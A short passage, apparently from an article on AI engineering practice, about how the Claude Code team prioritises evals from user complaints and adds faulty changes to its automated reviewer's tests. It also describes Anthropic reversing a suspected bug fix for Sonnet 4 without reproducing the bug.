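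Teams can't write an eval for every complaint, so the Claude Code team ranks the problems that users report and writes evals for the most important ones first. When a faulty code change causes an incident, the team adds that change to the tests for its automated reviewer, to check that future versions catch it. Willison sees this constant revision of the automated checks as the key to trusting them.

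A team also shouldn't insist on a test before it acts. In September 2025, Anthropic suspected that the bug in its token shortcut had also affected Sonnet 4, but couldn't reproduce it there despite extensive investigation. It reversed the change for that model anyway. Suspicion was enough to justify this because the bug was serious and the change was easy to reverse.
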